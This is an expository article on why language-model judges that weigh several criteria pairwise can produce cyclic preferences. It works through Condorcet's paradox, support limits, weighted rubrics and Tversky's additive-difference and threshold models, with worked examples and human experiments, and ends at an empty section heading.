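# How judging by several criteria can produce cyclic preferences

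## Judges, criteria and cyclic preferences

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. It mostly judges answers from other language models, doing work that human raters used to do, but at lower cost and in much larger quantities. It usually weighs several criteria at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and short. Its preferences can then form a cycle, in which it prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each criterion alone ranks the three answers consistently. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in elections, where each voter corresponds to one of the judge's criteria.

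### What judges do

Developers use judges to rank models and to supply rewards for training them. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of ranking. Each model answers the same instructions, the judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer, and each model's rank depends on how often its answers win. AlpacaEval, a popular test of this type, uses GPT-4-Turbo as its baseline.

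Training works differently because it needs a number to increase. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. People choose between pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that scores each answer in line with those choices, and they then tune the language model towards answers with high scores. A judge can make the choices instead of people. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists this "learning from AI feedback", along with automatic model evaluation, as an application of judges that compare pairs.

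The judge can work pointwise or pairwise. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and several models each write an answer. A pointwise judge scores each answer by itself and the scores are compared afterwards, so an answer that gets 8 out of 10 beats one that gets 6. A pairwise judge sees two answers in the same prompt and names the better one. Some pairwise judges may also declare a tie or report that the case is unclear, as *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences and pointwise judging with tasks that need an absolute mark, such as reward modelling and grading students' work.

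A criterion is one respect in which a judge compares answers, such as correctness or concision. If the answers give advice on removing a stain from wool, correctness is whether the advice would remove the stain without ruining the wool, and concision is how briefly the advice is given. A rubric is a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights or a scoring scale, for example "correctness 50%, completeness 30%, concision 20%". A principle is a short instruction saying what to prefer, such as "prefer the answer that needs only things found in most kitchens". Developers may give the judge a single principle, or draw one from a list for each comparison.

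Judges do not always get a rubric. In the baseline setting of *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), the prompt contains only the user's instruction and the two answers, so the judge has to choose its own criteria. Even a prompt that names criteria may not specify how to weigh them. A sample pointwise prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a single whole number from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and gives no weights. If one answer is more accurate and another is clearer, the judge must decide for itself how much each quality counts. Training does not necessarily settle the weights either. The usual method rewards a judge for reaching the right verdict and, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, gives no direct supervision at the point where the judge picks and weighs its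 criteria.

Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. Suppose a judge compares three answers, one recommending vinegar, one salt, and one a trip to the dry cleaner. If it prefers the vinegar answer to the salt answer, and the salt answer to the dry cleaner answer, it should also prefer the vinegar answer to the dry cleaner answer. If it prefers the dry cleaner answer to the vinegar answer instead, the three verdicts form a cycle.

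Pointwise judging with one fixed score per answer cannot produce a cycle, because if 8 beats 6 and 6 beats 5, then 8 beats 5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) states that a comparison is transitive if it depends only on comparing two real numbers, each derived from one answer independently of the other. Pairwise judging can produce cycles because the judge may attend to different things in different pairs.

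### Condorcet's paradox, with voters and then with criteria

Condorcet favoured deciding elections by pairwise majority, which compares candidates two at a time and picks the one preferred by more voters. His *Essay* of 1785 also describes the difficulty with this method. Three voters and three candidates are enough to show it, as in this example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

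| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every contest ends two to one, and the group's preferences are cyclic although no individual voter's are.

No consistent ranking can contain all of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so every voter must reject at least one link in this cycle. Here each voter rejects exactly one, and it is different for each: voter 1 puts A above C, voter 2 puts B above A, and voter 3 puts C above B. Two voters therefore support each link and one opposes it. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) shows the same thing with matrices that record each voter's ranking as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Averaging the three matrices gives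 a margin of one third for each link of the cycle.

The same arithmetic applies when the voters are criteria instead of people. Suppose a judge ranks three answers to the question about the jumper A, B, C on correctness, B, C, A on completeness, and C, A, B on concision. Suppose also that it follows criterion majority, the rule that the answer winning on more criteria, or on more of their total weight, wins the comparison. It will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each win has a support of two thirds, where support means the share of the criteria, by weight, that favour one answer over the other. Economists and philosophers treated criteria as voters long before language models existed. Kenneth May did so in 1954 to explain cycles in the choices of individual people.

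The pattern also occurs in measurements that were not designed to produce it. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats the metrics of a benchmark as voters and compares three older language models on a set of formal-logic questions. From best to worst, the order was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 by accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 by response time; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 by brevity of output. These rankings have the same structure as Condorcet's table, so two of the three metrics put GPT-4 over Qwen1.5, two put Qwen1.5 over GPT-3.5, and two put GPT-3.5 over GPT-4. The case is evidence that real criteria can conflict in the way a cycle requires, but because no judge took part, it doesn't show how a judge would have combined them.

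In the 1980s, Susan Hurley objected to treating criteria as voters, arguing that a person can change their mind about a given set of options, while a moral criterion can rank them in only one way. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and she held that this requirement makes no sense for criteria. Condorcet's paradox requires only one combination that produces a cycle, and a judge that sees new answers to new questions all day has many chances to meet one. If Hurley is right, her point affects which combinations one should expect, and so how frequent cycles are.

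### Why a cycle matters

In Condorcet's example, no candidate is the best, because for each one there is another that a majority prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines a Condorcet winner as an alternative that beats or ties with every other in pairwise contests, and here there is none. If a developer asks a judge for the best of three answers and the judge's preferences form the same kind of cycle, each answer loses to one of the other two.

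A larger set of responses can contain both a cycle and a clear winner. Liu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them, with 53, 52 and 51 per cent. The cycle prevents a consistent ranking of those three but doesn't affect which response comes first.

Cyclic preferences also make rankings depend on which comparisons someone happened to make. Suppose a judge prefers model A's answers to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's, and the models are ranked by their results against a fixed baseline. With A as the baseline, C wins and B loses, so the order is C, A, B. With B as the baseline the order is A, B, C, and with C it is B, C, A, so each model comes first once. A knockout has the same problem, because the model that sits out the first round always wins the second.

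Xu and colleagues found that when GPT-4-Turbo judges 20 models, the ranking changes with the choice of baseline model. Yet when they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the judge's preferences over all instructions, they found no case of one model beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. They found a milder inconsistency in the sizes of the win rates. For example, model A might narrowly beat B, and B might narrowly beat C, while A's margin over C is far from what those two results imply. A ranking that depends on its baseline is therefore a sign of inconsistent comparisons, but it does not prove that there is a cycle.

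In training, a reward is a single number per answer. To reproduce the cycle, the scores would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. Liu and colleagues prove that, where no two answers tie, a score that agrees with every majority preference exists if and only if the preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. The only condition on the score is that the answer with majority support gets the higher number, so a different formula for turning preferences into scores does not help. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so it makes sense to look for cycles in triples of answers. Their theorem is about groups of human labellers, but the proof uses only the shares for and against each answer, so it also applies when those shares come from criteria.

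Developers fit a score anyway, often with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. If three answers follow Condorcet's pattern and each beats the next two thirds of the time, the fitted scores come out equal, because each answer wins as often as it loses. The reward model then rates all three answers the same, even though judges preferred one answer to the other by two to one in every pair.

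### Majority cycles and verdict cycles

"Cycle" can mean two things. In a majority cycle, each answer beats the next on a majority of the criteria. Finding one requires ranking the answers on each criterion and counting, but no overall verdict from the judge. A verdict cycle is a cycle among the verdicts a judge actually gave, whatever caused it. Finding one requires only the record of comparisons.

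Either can occur without the other. If correctness orders the answers A, B, C and the judge lets correctness decide every comparison, its verdicts will be transitive even when the majority of criteria goes round in a circle. The opposite case is easy to find too. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare summaries on one criterion at a time, and each judge still produced cycles on some of the documents when coherence was the only thing in question. Conflict between listed criteria cannot explain those. (One could say that coherence is itself a bundle of smaller criteria, and perhaps it is, but nearly equal summaries and an unsteady judge would be enough.)

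Verdict cycles can have other causes. Xu and colleagues traced part of the inconsistency they saw to position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) guard against this by asking the judge about each pair in both orders and recording a tie unless it picks the same answer both times. They also suspect the judges' training data, because many open-ended comparisons have no agreed winner even among people, and a judge trained on them may become inconsistent too.

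How people interpret a cycle of verdicts depends on which of these causes they have in mind. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) recalls a tradition, going back to the statisticians Kendall and Smith, that treats cycles as faults and counts circular triads to test whether a judge is reliable. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, take nearly the opposite view. They repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between jokes, between people to sacrifice in a driverless-car dilemma, between cities by population and between isotopes by half-life. In nearly all cases they could reject the hypothesis that a model had a single underlying ranking with random noise. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the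 old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and his co-authors rule out the simplest explanation based on noise, but they do not establish that the models were counting criteria. They mention comparison along several dimensions as a possible cause, but they test a different one, a mixture in which each choice follows one of several consistent rankings and the cycle appears only in the totals. They also found inconsistency beyond noise in comparisons of city populations, where only one quantity matters. None of their four tasks involves judging answers to a user.

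We therefore can't infer much about a judge's criteria from a verdict cycle alone, or predict much about its verdicts from a majority cycle alone. Keeping the two kinds of cycle separate, we need to ask when several criteria, each consistent, produce cycles, and whether judges that follow a rubric, or that draw a principle for each comparison, produce them more or less often.

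## How a majority of criteria produces a cycle

A judge marks three answers to the question about red wine on a wool jumper, scoring each out of 10 on three equally weighted criteria. Answer A gives clear steps, but one is to soak the jumper in hot water, which would shrink it. Answer B describes a safe treatment and adds a paragraph on why it works. Answer C says to blot the stain and find a dry cleaner, which is sound advice but not much help at home.

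| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Answer B | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Answer C | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The answers rank A, B, C on helpfulness, B, C, A on correctness, and C, A, B on concision. By criterion majority, A therefore beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria.

| Pair | Ahead on helpfulness | Ahead on correctness | Ahead on concision | Result |
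|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B and C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| C and A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

When the judge counts criteria, the size of each lead doesn't matter. B's lead of 6 marks over A on correctness counts for no more than A's lead of 1 mark over B on concision. (Adding up the marks would put B first with 22, C second with 21 and A last with 20, and totals cannot cycle.) A's mark for correctness could be anything from 0 to 6 without changing any pairwise result. But a small change can end the cycle if it reverses the order of two options on one criterion. If B had 8.5 for concision instead of 7, it would beat A as well as C, and the judge's order would be B, C, A.

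### The limit on support

Each win in the example has two-thirds support. Different marks or weights could make one of the wins stronger, but not all three at once.

The reason is that each criterion, like each of Condorcet's voters, must oppose at least one of the three wins and so can back at most two. Now add up the three supports. A criterion with weight w contributes w to the total for each win that it backs, so it contributes at most 2w. The weights sum to 1, which gives

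support(A over B) + support(B over C) + support(C over A) ≤ 2.

The smallest of three numbers cannot exceed their average, so the weakest win has support of at most 2/3. The worked example reaches this limit.

The cycle can persist even when one of the three criteria has little weight. Suppose helpfulness and correctness weigh 0.45 each and concision only 0.10. A still beats B and C still beats A, now with a support of 0.55 each, and B still beats C with 0.90.

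The total falls below 2 when some criterion supports only one of the wins, as a criterion with the order C, B, A would. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, give an example of this with money. A fund manager rewards a broker for picking the portfolio that earns most over the year. Portfolio A pays $4m with probability 2/3 and $1m otherwise, portfolio B always pays $3m, and portfolio C pays $5m with probability 1/3 and $2m otherwise. The payments of A and C are independent, so there are four possible outcomes. Each outcome ranks the portfolios as a criterion would, with its probability as its weight.

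| A pays | C pays | Probability | Order of the portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | $2m | 4/9 | A, B, C |
| $4m | $5m | 2/9 | C, A, B |
| $1m | $2m | 2/9 | B, C, A |
| $1m | $5m | 1/9 | C, B, A |

A earns more than B with probability 6/9, B more than C with probability 6/9, and C more than A with probability 5/9. These probabilities add up to 17/9, which is 1/9 less than 2. The difference is the probability of the outcome in the bottom row.

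The argument extends to longer cycles of k answers. No ranking can support all k wins, because it would have to place the first answer above itself. Each criterion therefore supports at most k − 1 wins, so the wins' supports sum to at most k − 1 and the weakest is at most (k − 1)/k. That limit is 3/4 for four answers and 9/10 for ten. A set of k equally weighted criteria reaches it when each ranking starts one place further round the cycle than the previous one, as in the worked example with three criteria.

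With enough options, even overwhelming majorities of criteria can produce a cycle. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone who ranks options on twelve equally important dimensions and finds one option ahead of another on eleven of them. The rule "choose whichever is ahead on at least eleven of the twelve" can produce a cycle once the number of options, k, reaches twelve, because (k − 1)/k is then 11/12. This is so even though a lead on eleven dimensions makes it very tempting to call an option the better one.

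A cycle of more than three answers can include a win on every criterion. This is impossible in a cycle of three, because the other two wins each need more than half the weight, so at least one criterion supports both of them and therefore opposes the third. Suppose the worked example also includes A2, a careless copy of answer A that scores 8 for helpfulness, 2 for correctness and 7.5 for concision. A beats A2 on every criterion, but A2 still beats B by two to one, B beats C, and C beats A, so the four answers form a cycle. A judge might look for the best answer by comparing two answers, then comparing the winner with the next answer, and so on. If it compares C with A, then the winner with B, and then that winner with A2, it chooses A2, although A is better on every criterion.

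The limit applies to support among the criteria, not to the judge's final verdict. A judge that counts criteria without error will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time, so its three win rates are 100 per cent even though the support behind each verdict is only two thirds. The limit would apply to win rates if the judge drew one criterion at random for each comparison and followed it. Butler and Pogrebna describe a chooser of this type, who has three equally likely rankings in Condorcet's pattern and picks the winner of each pair two times in three. A judge that goes round a cycle with win rates of 95 per cent may well be counting criteria, but it cannot be following single rankings drawn from the same mixture for every pair.

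### Adding a fourth criterion

Suppose the judge also scores style, giving A 8, B 6 and C 5. With the four criteria weighted equally, A beats B by three to one and B beats C by three to one. But A scores higher than C on helpfulness and style and lower on correctness and concision, so A and C tie and the preferences no longer form a cycle.

The same thing happens whatever order style puts the answers in. In a strict cycle, every answer beats the next, with no ties. With four equal criteria, each win needs the backing of at least three, so the three wins in a strict cycle of three answers need at least nine backings in total. Each criterion can back at most two of the wins, so four criteria can supply at most eight. In terms of support, each win would need at least 3/4, but the weakest can have at most 2/3.

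In practice, the cycle can still occur in two cases. If the judge must name a winner in a tie and picks C over A, perhaps because it falls back on correctness, its verdicts form the cycle again. The cycle also remains if all three answers have the same mark for style, because style then favors no answer and each win is by two criteria to one. *A Continuous Rating Method for Preferential Voting* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2008) counts a tied vote as half a vote for each side. On that convention, the support for each win would be 2.5 out of 4, which is below 3/4 but still a majority.

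Four answers can form a strict cycle under four equal criteria, even when no marks are tied. An example uses the same marks for A, B and C and adds a new answer, D.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Concision | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Answer B | 6 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Answer C | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Answer D | 4 | 5 | 8.5 | 9 |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three criteria to one. This support of 3/4 is the most that every win in a cycle of four can have. The two remaining pairs, A with C and B with D, are tied at two criteria each. Because of these ties, no three of the answers form a strict cycle. Liu and colleagues show that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, but their result holds only when every pair has a winner.

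A developer who goes from three equal criteria to four rules out strict cycles of three answers, but going on to five makes them possible again. With five criteria, each win needs the support of at least three, so the three wins need at least nine supporting judgments in total. Five criteria can supply up to ten, since each can support two of the three wins. Six criteria can also produce a strict cycle if each of the three original rankings occurs twice, so that every win is by four to two.

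### Unequal weights

Rubrics often give some criteria more weight than others, so whether a cycle can occur depends on the weights as well as the number of criteria. For any weights, if no criterion gives two answers the same mark, three answers can form a strict cycle exactly when the criteria can be split into three groups that each have less than half of the total weight.

Such a split is enough to produce a cycle. Suppose every criterion in the first group ranks the answers A, B, C, every criterion in the second ranks them B, C, A, and every criterion in the third ranks them C, A, B. Only the second group ranks B above A, and it has less than half the total weight, so A beats B. Likewise, B beats C because only the third group ranks C above B, and C beats A because only the first ranks A above C.

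The condition is necessary for a strict cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Every criterion opposes at least one of these wins. We can therefore group the criteria by a win each one opposes, choosing either win if a criterion opposes two. All the criteria in the first group oppose A's win over B. Since A won, the criteria against it weigh less than half in total, and so does the group. The same holds for the other two groups.

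A cycle is possible with weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.3 for correctness, 0.2 for concision and 0.2 for style, because the criteria can form three groups: helpfulness (0.3), correctness (0.3), and concision with style (0.4). The cycle occurs only if style ranks the three answers C, A, B, as concision does. A then beats B with a support of 0.7, B beats C with 0.6, and C beats A with 0.7. If style ranks them in any other order, at least one pair ties at 0.5. The style marks used above give the order A, B, C, so A and C tie.

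A quick way to find a split is to write the criteria in a row and add up their weights from the left until the total passes one half. The criterion that takes the total past one half is the first group, the criteria before it are the second, and the criteria after it are the third. The second and third groups must each weigh less than half, and so does the first unless that criterion alone weighs half or more. Otherwise, the method fails only if the running total is exactly one half at some point, as it always is with four equal weights. Three answers can therefore form a cycle if no set of criteria adds up to exactly half and no single criterion weighs more than half.

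A rubric of 50 per cent for correctness, 30 for completeness and 20 for concision cannot produce a strict cycle, because completeness and concision together only equal the weight of correctness. Changing the weights to 49, 31 and 20 makes a cycle possible, because completeness and concision together can then defeat correctness, with a support of 0.51. The two rubrics would still give the same results on most sets of answers.

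Four answers can form a strict cycle exactly when every criterion weighs less than half, with no exception for exact halves. The same proof works with four groups instead of three, each again weighing less than half. If the running total reaches exactly one half, the remaining criteria also weigh half in total. Each weighs less than half, so there are at least two of them, and they can be divided into two groups that each weigh less than half.

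### Any pattern of wins is possible

A majority of criteria can produce any pattern of preferences, including a cycle. McGarvey (1953) proved this for simple majority decisions in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*. For any list of answers, and any choice of a winner or a tie for each pair, there is a set of consistent rankings whose majorities match all of those choices.

One way to prove this is to add two criteria for each pair that should have a winner. If X should beat Y, the first criterion ranks X first, Y second and all the other answers below them in some order. The second ranks the other answers first, in the reverse order, followed by X and then Y. Both criteria put X above Y, but they disagree on every other pair and so cancel out there. After this is done for every pair that should have a winner, each intended winner leads by exactly two criteria, and the remaining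 pairs tie.

A set of m answers has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the method needs at most m(m − 1) criteria, the number that *What Majority Decisions Are Possible* gives for McGarvey's own proof. For the cycle in the worked example, the method produces six criteria. Two have the order A, B, C, two have B, C, A, and two have C, A, B. These are the rankings by helpfulness, correctness and concision, each used twice.

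Ten answers would need up to 90 criteria, and each winning answer would win by 46 to 44. Stearns later found a construction that needs only about as many criteria as there are answers, but a rubric with four or five criteria still cannot produce every pattern among ten answers. The theorem also does not show how often judges' criteria conflict in this way.

If a judge's criteria are unknown, no record of which answers it prefers, however strange, can refute the claim that it decides by a majority of criteria, because some set of criteria would always fit the record. To test the claim, one has to specify the criteria first, work out which answer each of them favours, and then check whether the verdicts follow the majority.

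### May's experiment with marriage partners

Kenneth May ran a small test of this kind on people. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he argued that economists' utility theory, which places each option on a single scale, cannot describe many actual preferences even approximately. He based this on a theoretical argument that people who use many criteria will have circular preferences, and on experiments in which such preferences appeared.

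Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe one of the experiments. May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Candidate B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| Candidate C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

From best to worst, the candidates rank A, B, C on intelligence; B, C, A on looks; and C, A, B on wealth. These are the same orders as for helpfulness, correctness and concision in the worked example, so a student who favors whichever candidate is better on more attributes will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

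Seventeen of the 62 students, or 27 per cent, gave cyclic answers. All seventeen cycles ran in the direction predicted by counting the attributes that favour each option. May took this as evidence that these students were choosing the option that was better on most attributes.

The direction of the cycles is good evidence that students were counting criteria, although slips could account for some of the seventeen. Pure guessing would make both directions equally likely, so it would be almost impossible for all seventeen cycles to run the same way. But a student who ranks the candidates A, B, C by intelligence, and gives the wrong answer only when comparing A with C, produces the same cycle as one who counts criteria. Suppose all 62 students ranked by intelligence and had the same chance of a slip on every pair. The predicted cycle would be most common at a slip rate of one third, and even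 then only about nine students would be expected to show it. Four or five others would be expected to show the reverse cycle, which nobody did. Simple slips therefore do not explain the result well.

The other 45 students gave consistent rankings, and 21 of them ranked the candidates by intelligence. Bar-Hillel and Margalit conclude that most students either treated one attribute as overriding or traded the attributes off against each other. They add that people are more inclined to make trade-offs once they notice that their preferences form a cycle. They also note that May ran the experiment rather informally and that the choices were hypothetical.

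Later studies give mixed evidence on whether people have cyclic preferences. *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018) cites work by Humphrey in which cyclic preferences persisted when people faced the same three options a second time. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, however, participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, and four models that assume transitive preferences explained their choices better than four that allow cycles. That result is for participants as a whole, so a minority could still have chosen by counting the criteria on which each option was better. May's candidates have the pattern of strengths and weaknesses that makes such counting produce a cycle.

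Butler and Pogrebna's experiment is a reason to look at the direction of a cycle as well as its frequency. They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick eleven sets of three lotteries and asked about each pair twice. In one set, lottery X paid £15, £15 or £3 with equal probability, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5 with equal probability. About 60 per cent of the students gave cyclic answers to this set each time. Someone who always chose the lottery more likely to pay more would prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The most common pattern was the reverse, with Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, so a majority count over the possible payments cannot explain it.

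## Which ways of combining criteria can cycle

Counting wins is only one way to combine criteria. A rule that scores each answer before comparing it with the others can never produce a cycle, but most rules that work on the differences between two answers can.

### Weighted sums and counts

The simplest rule adds up the scores. If s₁(X) is answer X's score on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight, and so on for n criteria, the total is

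S(X) = w₁s₁(X) + w₂s₂(X) + … + wₙsₙ(X),

and X beats Y when S(X) is greater than S(Y). *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) gives this formula for judges that mark each criterion pass or fail, and adds that such judges typically weight all criteria equally.

With fixed weights, A's lead over B is S(A) − S(B), B's lead over C is S(B) − S(C), and C's lead over A is S(C) − S(A). These leads always add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. In the wool jumper example, where the totals are 20 for A, 22 for B and 21 for C, the leads are −2, +1 and +1.

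The argument also holds for rules other than addition. A judge's preferences would still be transitive if it multiplied the scores, took the lowest one, or gave a bonus to answers that are both correct and concise, because each answer's scores would still produce one number. The weights can also differ between questions, as long as all the answers to one question get the same weights.

Criterion majority uses only the direction of each lead. X beats Y when

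w₁ sign(s₁(X) − s₁(Y)) + … + wₙ sign(sₙ(X) − sₙ(Y)) > 0,

where the sign is +1 for a lead, −1 for a deficit and 0 for a tie. Now the leads no longer cancel. On helpfulness, A is 3 marks ahead of B, B is 1 ahead of C, and C is 4 behind A. The marks add up to zero, but the signs are +1, +1 and −1, which add up to +1. Correctness and concision also leave +1 each, and this surplus lets all three answers win a comparison.

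### The additive-difference model

The psychologist Amos Tversky put both rules into one formula. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, supposed that a person choosing between two options takes the difference on each criterion, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. X beats Y when

φ₁(u₁(X) − u₁(Y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(X) − uₙ(Y)) > 0.

Here u₁(X) is how good the person finds X on the first criterion, and φ₁ is a "difference function" that determines how much a lead of a given size counts. Each φ is continuous and increases with the lead, and a deficit counts against an option as much as an equal lead counts for it, so φ(−d) = −φ(d). If every φ is a straight line through zero, the formula is a weighted sum. Criterion majority is a limiting case in which φ jumps from −1 to +1 at zero.

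Some rules fall between these two, with larger leads counting for more, but less than proportionally. In the jumper example, a judge could take the square root of each lead, so that a lead of 4 marks would count only twice as much as a lead of 1.

| Pair | Helpfulness | Correctness | Concision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +1.73 | −2.45 | +1.00 | +0.28 |
| B over C | +1.00 | +1.41 | −1.41 | +1.00 |
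| C over A | −2.00 | +2.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even though the judge used all the marks. The cycle also occurs if the judge raises the leads to any other power up to about 0.6 (the square root is the power 0.5). At powers closer to 1, which gives the plain sum, B's large lead in correctness is enough for B to beat A, so the three answers no longer form a cycle.

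Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, the additive difference model gives transitive preferences for all possible options if and only if every difference function is a straight line. With two criteria, the condition is that the two functions are the same apart from a change of scale, φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive t. With one criterion, preferences are always transitive.

With two criteria that both use the function φ, X wins when φ(d₁) + φ(d₂) is positive, that is, when φ(d₁) is greater than φ(−d₂). Because φ is increasing, this happens exactly when d₁ is greater than −d₂, or when d₁ + d₂ is positive. The rule therefore picks the same winner as adding d₁ and d₂, even if φ is a square root.

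With three criteria, if the options tie on any one, the result for two criteria applies to the other two, so all the functions must be the same φ after a change of scale. Suppose X leads Y by a and b on two criteria, and a deficit of c on the third balances these leads, so that φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(c). Suppose Y also ties with Z, with leads of a′ and b′ and a deficit of c′ on the same criteria. Transitivity requires X and Z to tie as well, so a deficit of c + c′ must balance leads of a + a′ and b + b′. Since a deficit of a balances a lead of a on the first criterion alone, and a deficit of b balances a lead of b on the second alone, a deficit of a + b must balance both leads together. Therefore φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(a + b), and the only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through zero.

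The proof uses ties, but slightly improving two of the options turns a failure of this kind into a strict cycle. The proof also assumes that scores can vary continuously. On a coarse scale, a curved function may produce no cycles. Even on a fine scale, the theorem guarantees only that some possible answers form a cycle, and a judge may never see those answers together.

Tversky thought that the way options are presented affects which rule people use. If political candidates each present all their views in turn, voters are likely to form an overall opinion of each candidate. If the candidates discuss one issue at a time, voters are more likely to compare them on each issue and then combine the results. A pointwise judge sees options in the first way, and a pairwise judge working through a list of criteria sees them in the second. Tversky also argued that comparing within a criterion is easier,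 because the two quantities are in the same units and the chooser can cancel out differences that are about equal.

### Thresholds

Two criteria are enough for a cycle if one of them decides only when the difference is large. Suppose a judge follows the rule "choose the more correct answer if the scores for correctness differ by more than 1.5; otherwise choose the more concise one". Three new answers have these scores:

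| | Correctness | Concision |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 1 |
| Answer B | 7 | 2 |
| Answer C | 6 | 3 |

B beats A because they differ by only 1 in correctness and B is more concise. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because it scores 2 higher in correctness. Adding the scores with equal weights would give each answer a total of 9.

This type of rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, is the additive-difference model with a difference function that is flat near zero, so small leads are ignored and large ones override everything else. The cycle appears here for any threshold of at least 1 but less than 2. With a smaller threshold, correctness decides all three pairs, and with a larger one, concision does.

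The rule is tempting when scores are unreliable. In Tversky's example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise, and therefore treats applicants within 3 IQ points of each other as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one. The difference between a 7 and an 8 for correctness from a language-model judge may also be unreliable, so a developer could write a similar rule into the prompt as a precaution.

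Ignoring small differences can also produce a cycle over a longer series of choices. Tversky imagined someone buying a car who starts with the basic model at $2,089 and accepts power steering, a radio, power brakes and so on, because each costs little compared with the car. By the end the price is $2,593, and the buyer would rather have the basic model. Similarly, a judge that ignored small losses of correctness could accept a series of slightly shorter, slightly less accurate answers, and then prefer the first answer to the last.

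### Tversky's experiments

To test whether people use thresholds, Tversky designed five gambles, a to e. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 for gamble a to 11/24 for gamble e, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series and the better chance when they were far apart.

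Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a first session, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern came back once a week for five weeks. Each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. For six of the eight, the preferences they showed in more than half of the trials for each pair were intransitive, and every violation of transitivity was in the predicted direction. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time.

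How many people showed a circular pattern depended on the spacing between the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the criterion for a circular pattern with the original gambles, but 6 did when the steps in probability were twice as large, and 8 did when the steps in the prize were smaller.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky picked 15 of 36 students from a first session, estimated how large a difference in intellectual ability each one treated as important, and designed new applicants around that threshold. Choices were cyclic in about 31 per cent of the triples of applicants. A threshold rule predicted 30 per cent, and random variation around a transitive order predicted 20 per cent. One student had attributed the cycles to a mistake, but called the rule a reasonable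 way to choose after Tversky explained it.

Tversky selected the people and designed the options to produce cycles, so his results cannot show how common cycles are, and he did not claim that they did. Researchers dispute whether the results show cyclic preferences at all. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that the conclusion remained controversial because of Tversky's statistical analysis. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders his data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and holds that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals is still lacking.

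The student with the 85 per cent figures may have used a threshold, or may have switched between several consistent rankings. Switching can also produce a cycle in the totals, but with five options the win rates around the cycle can then add up to at most 400 per cent. This student's rates add up to 410 per cent, and with 20 choices per pair the extra 10 points could easily be due to chance.

### Criteria that abstain on near-ties

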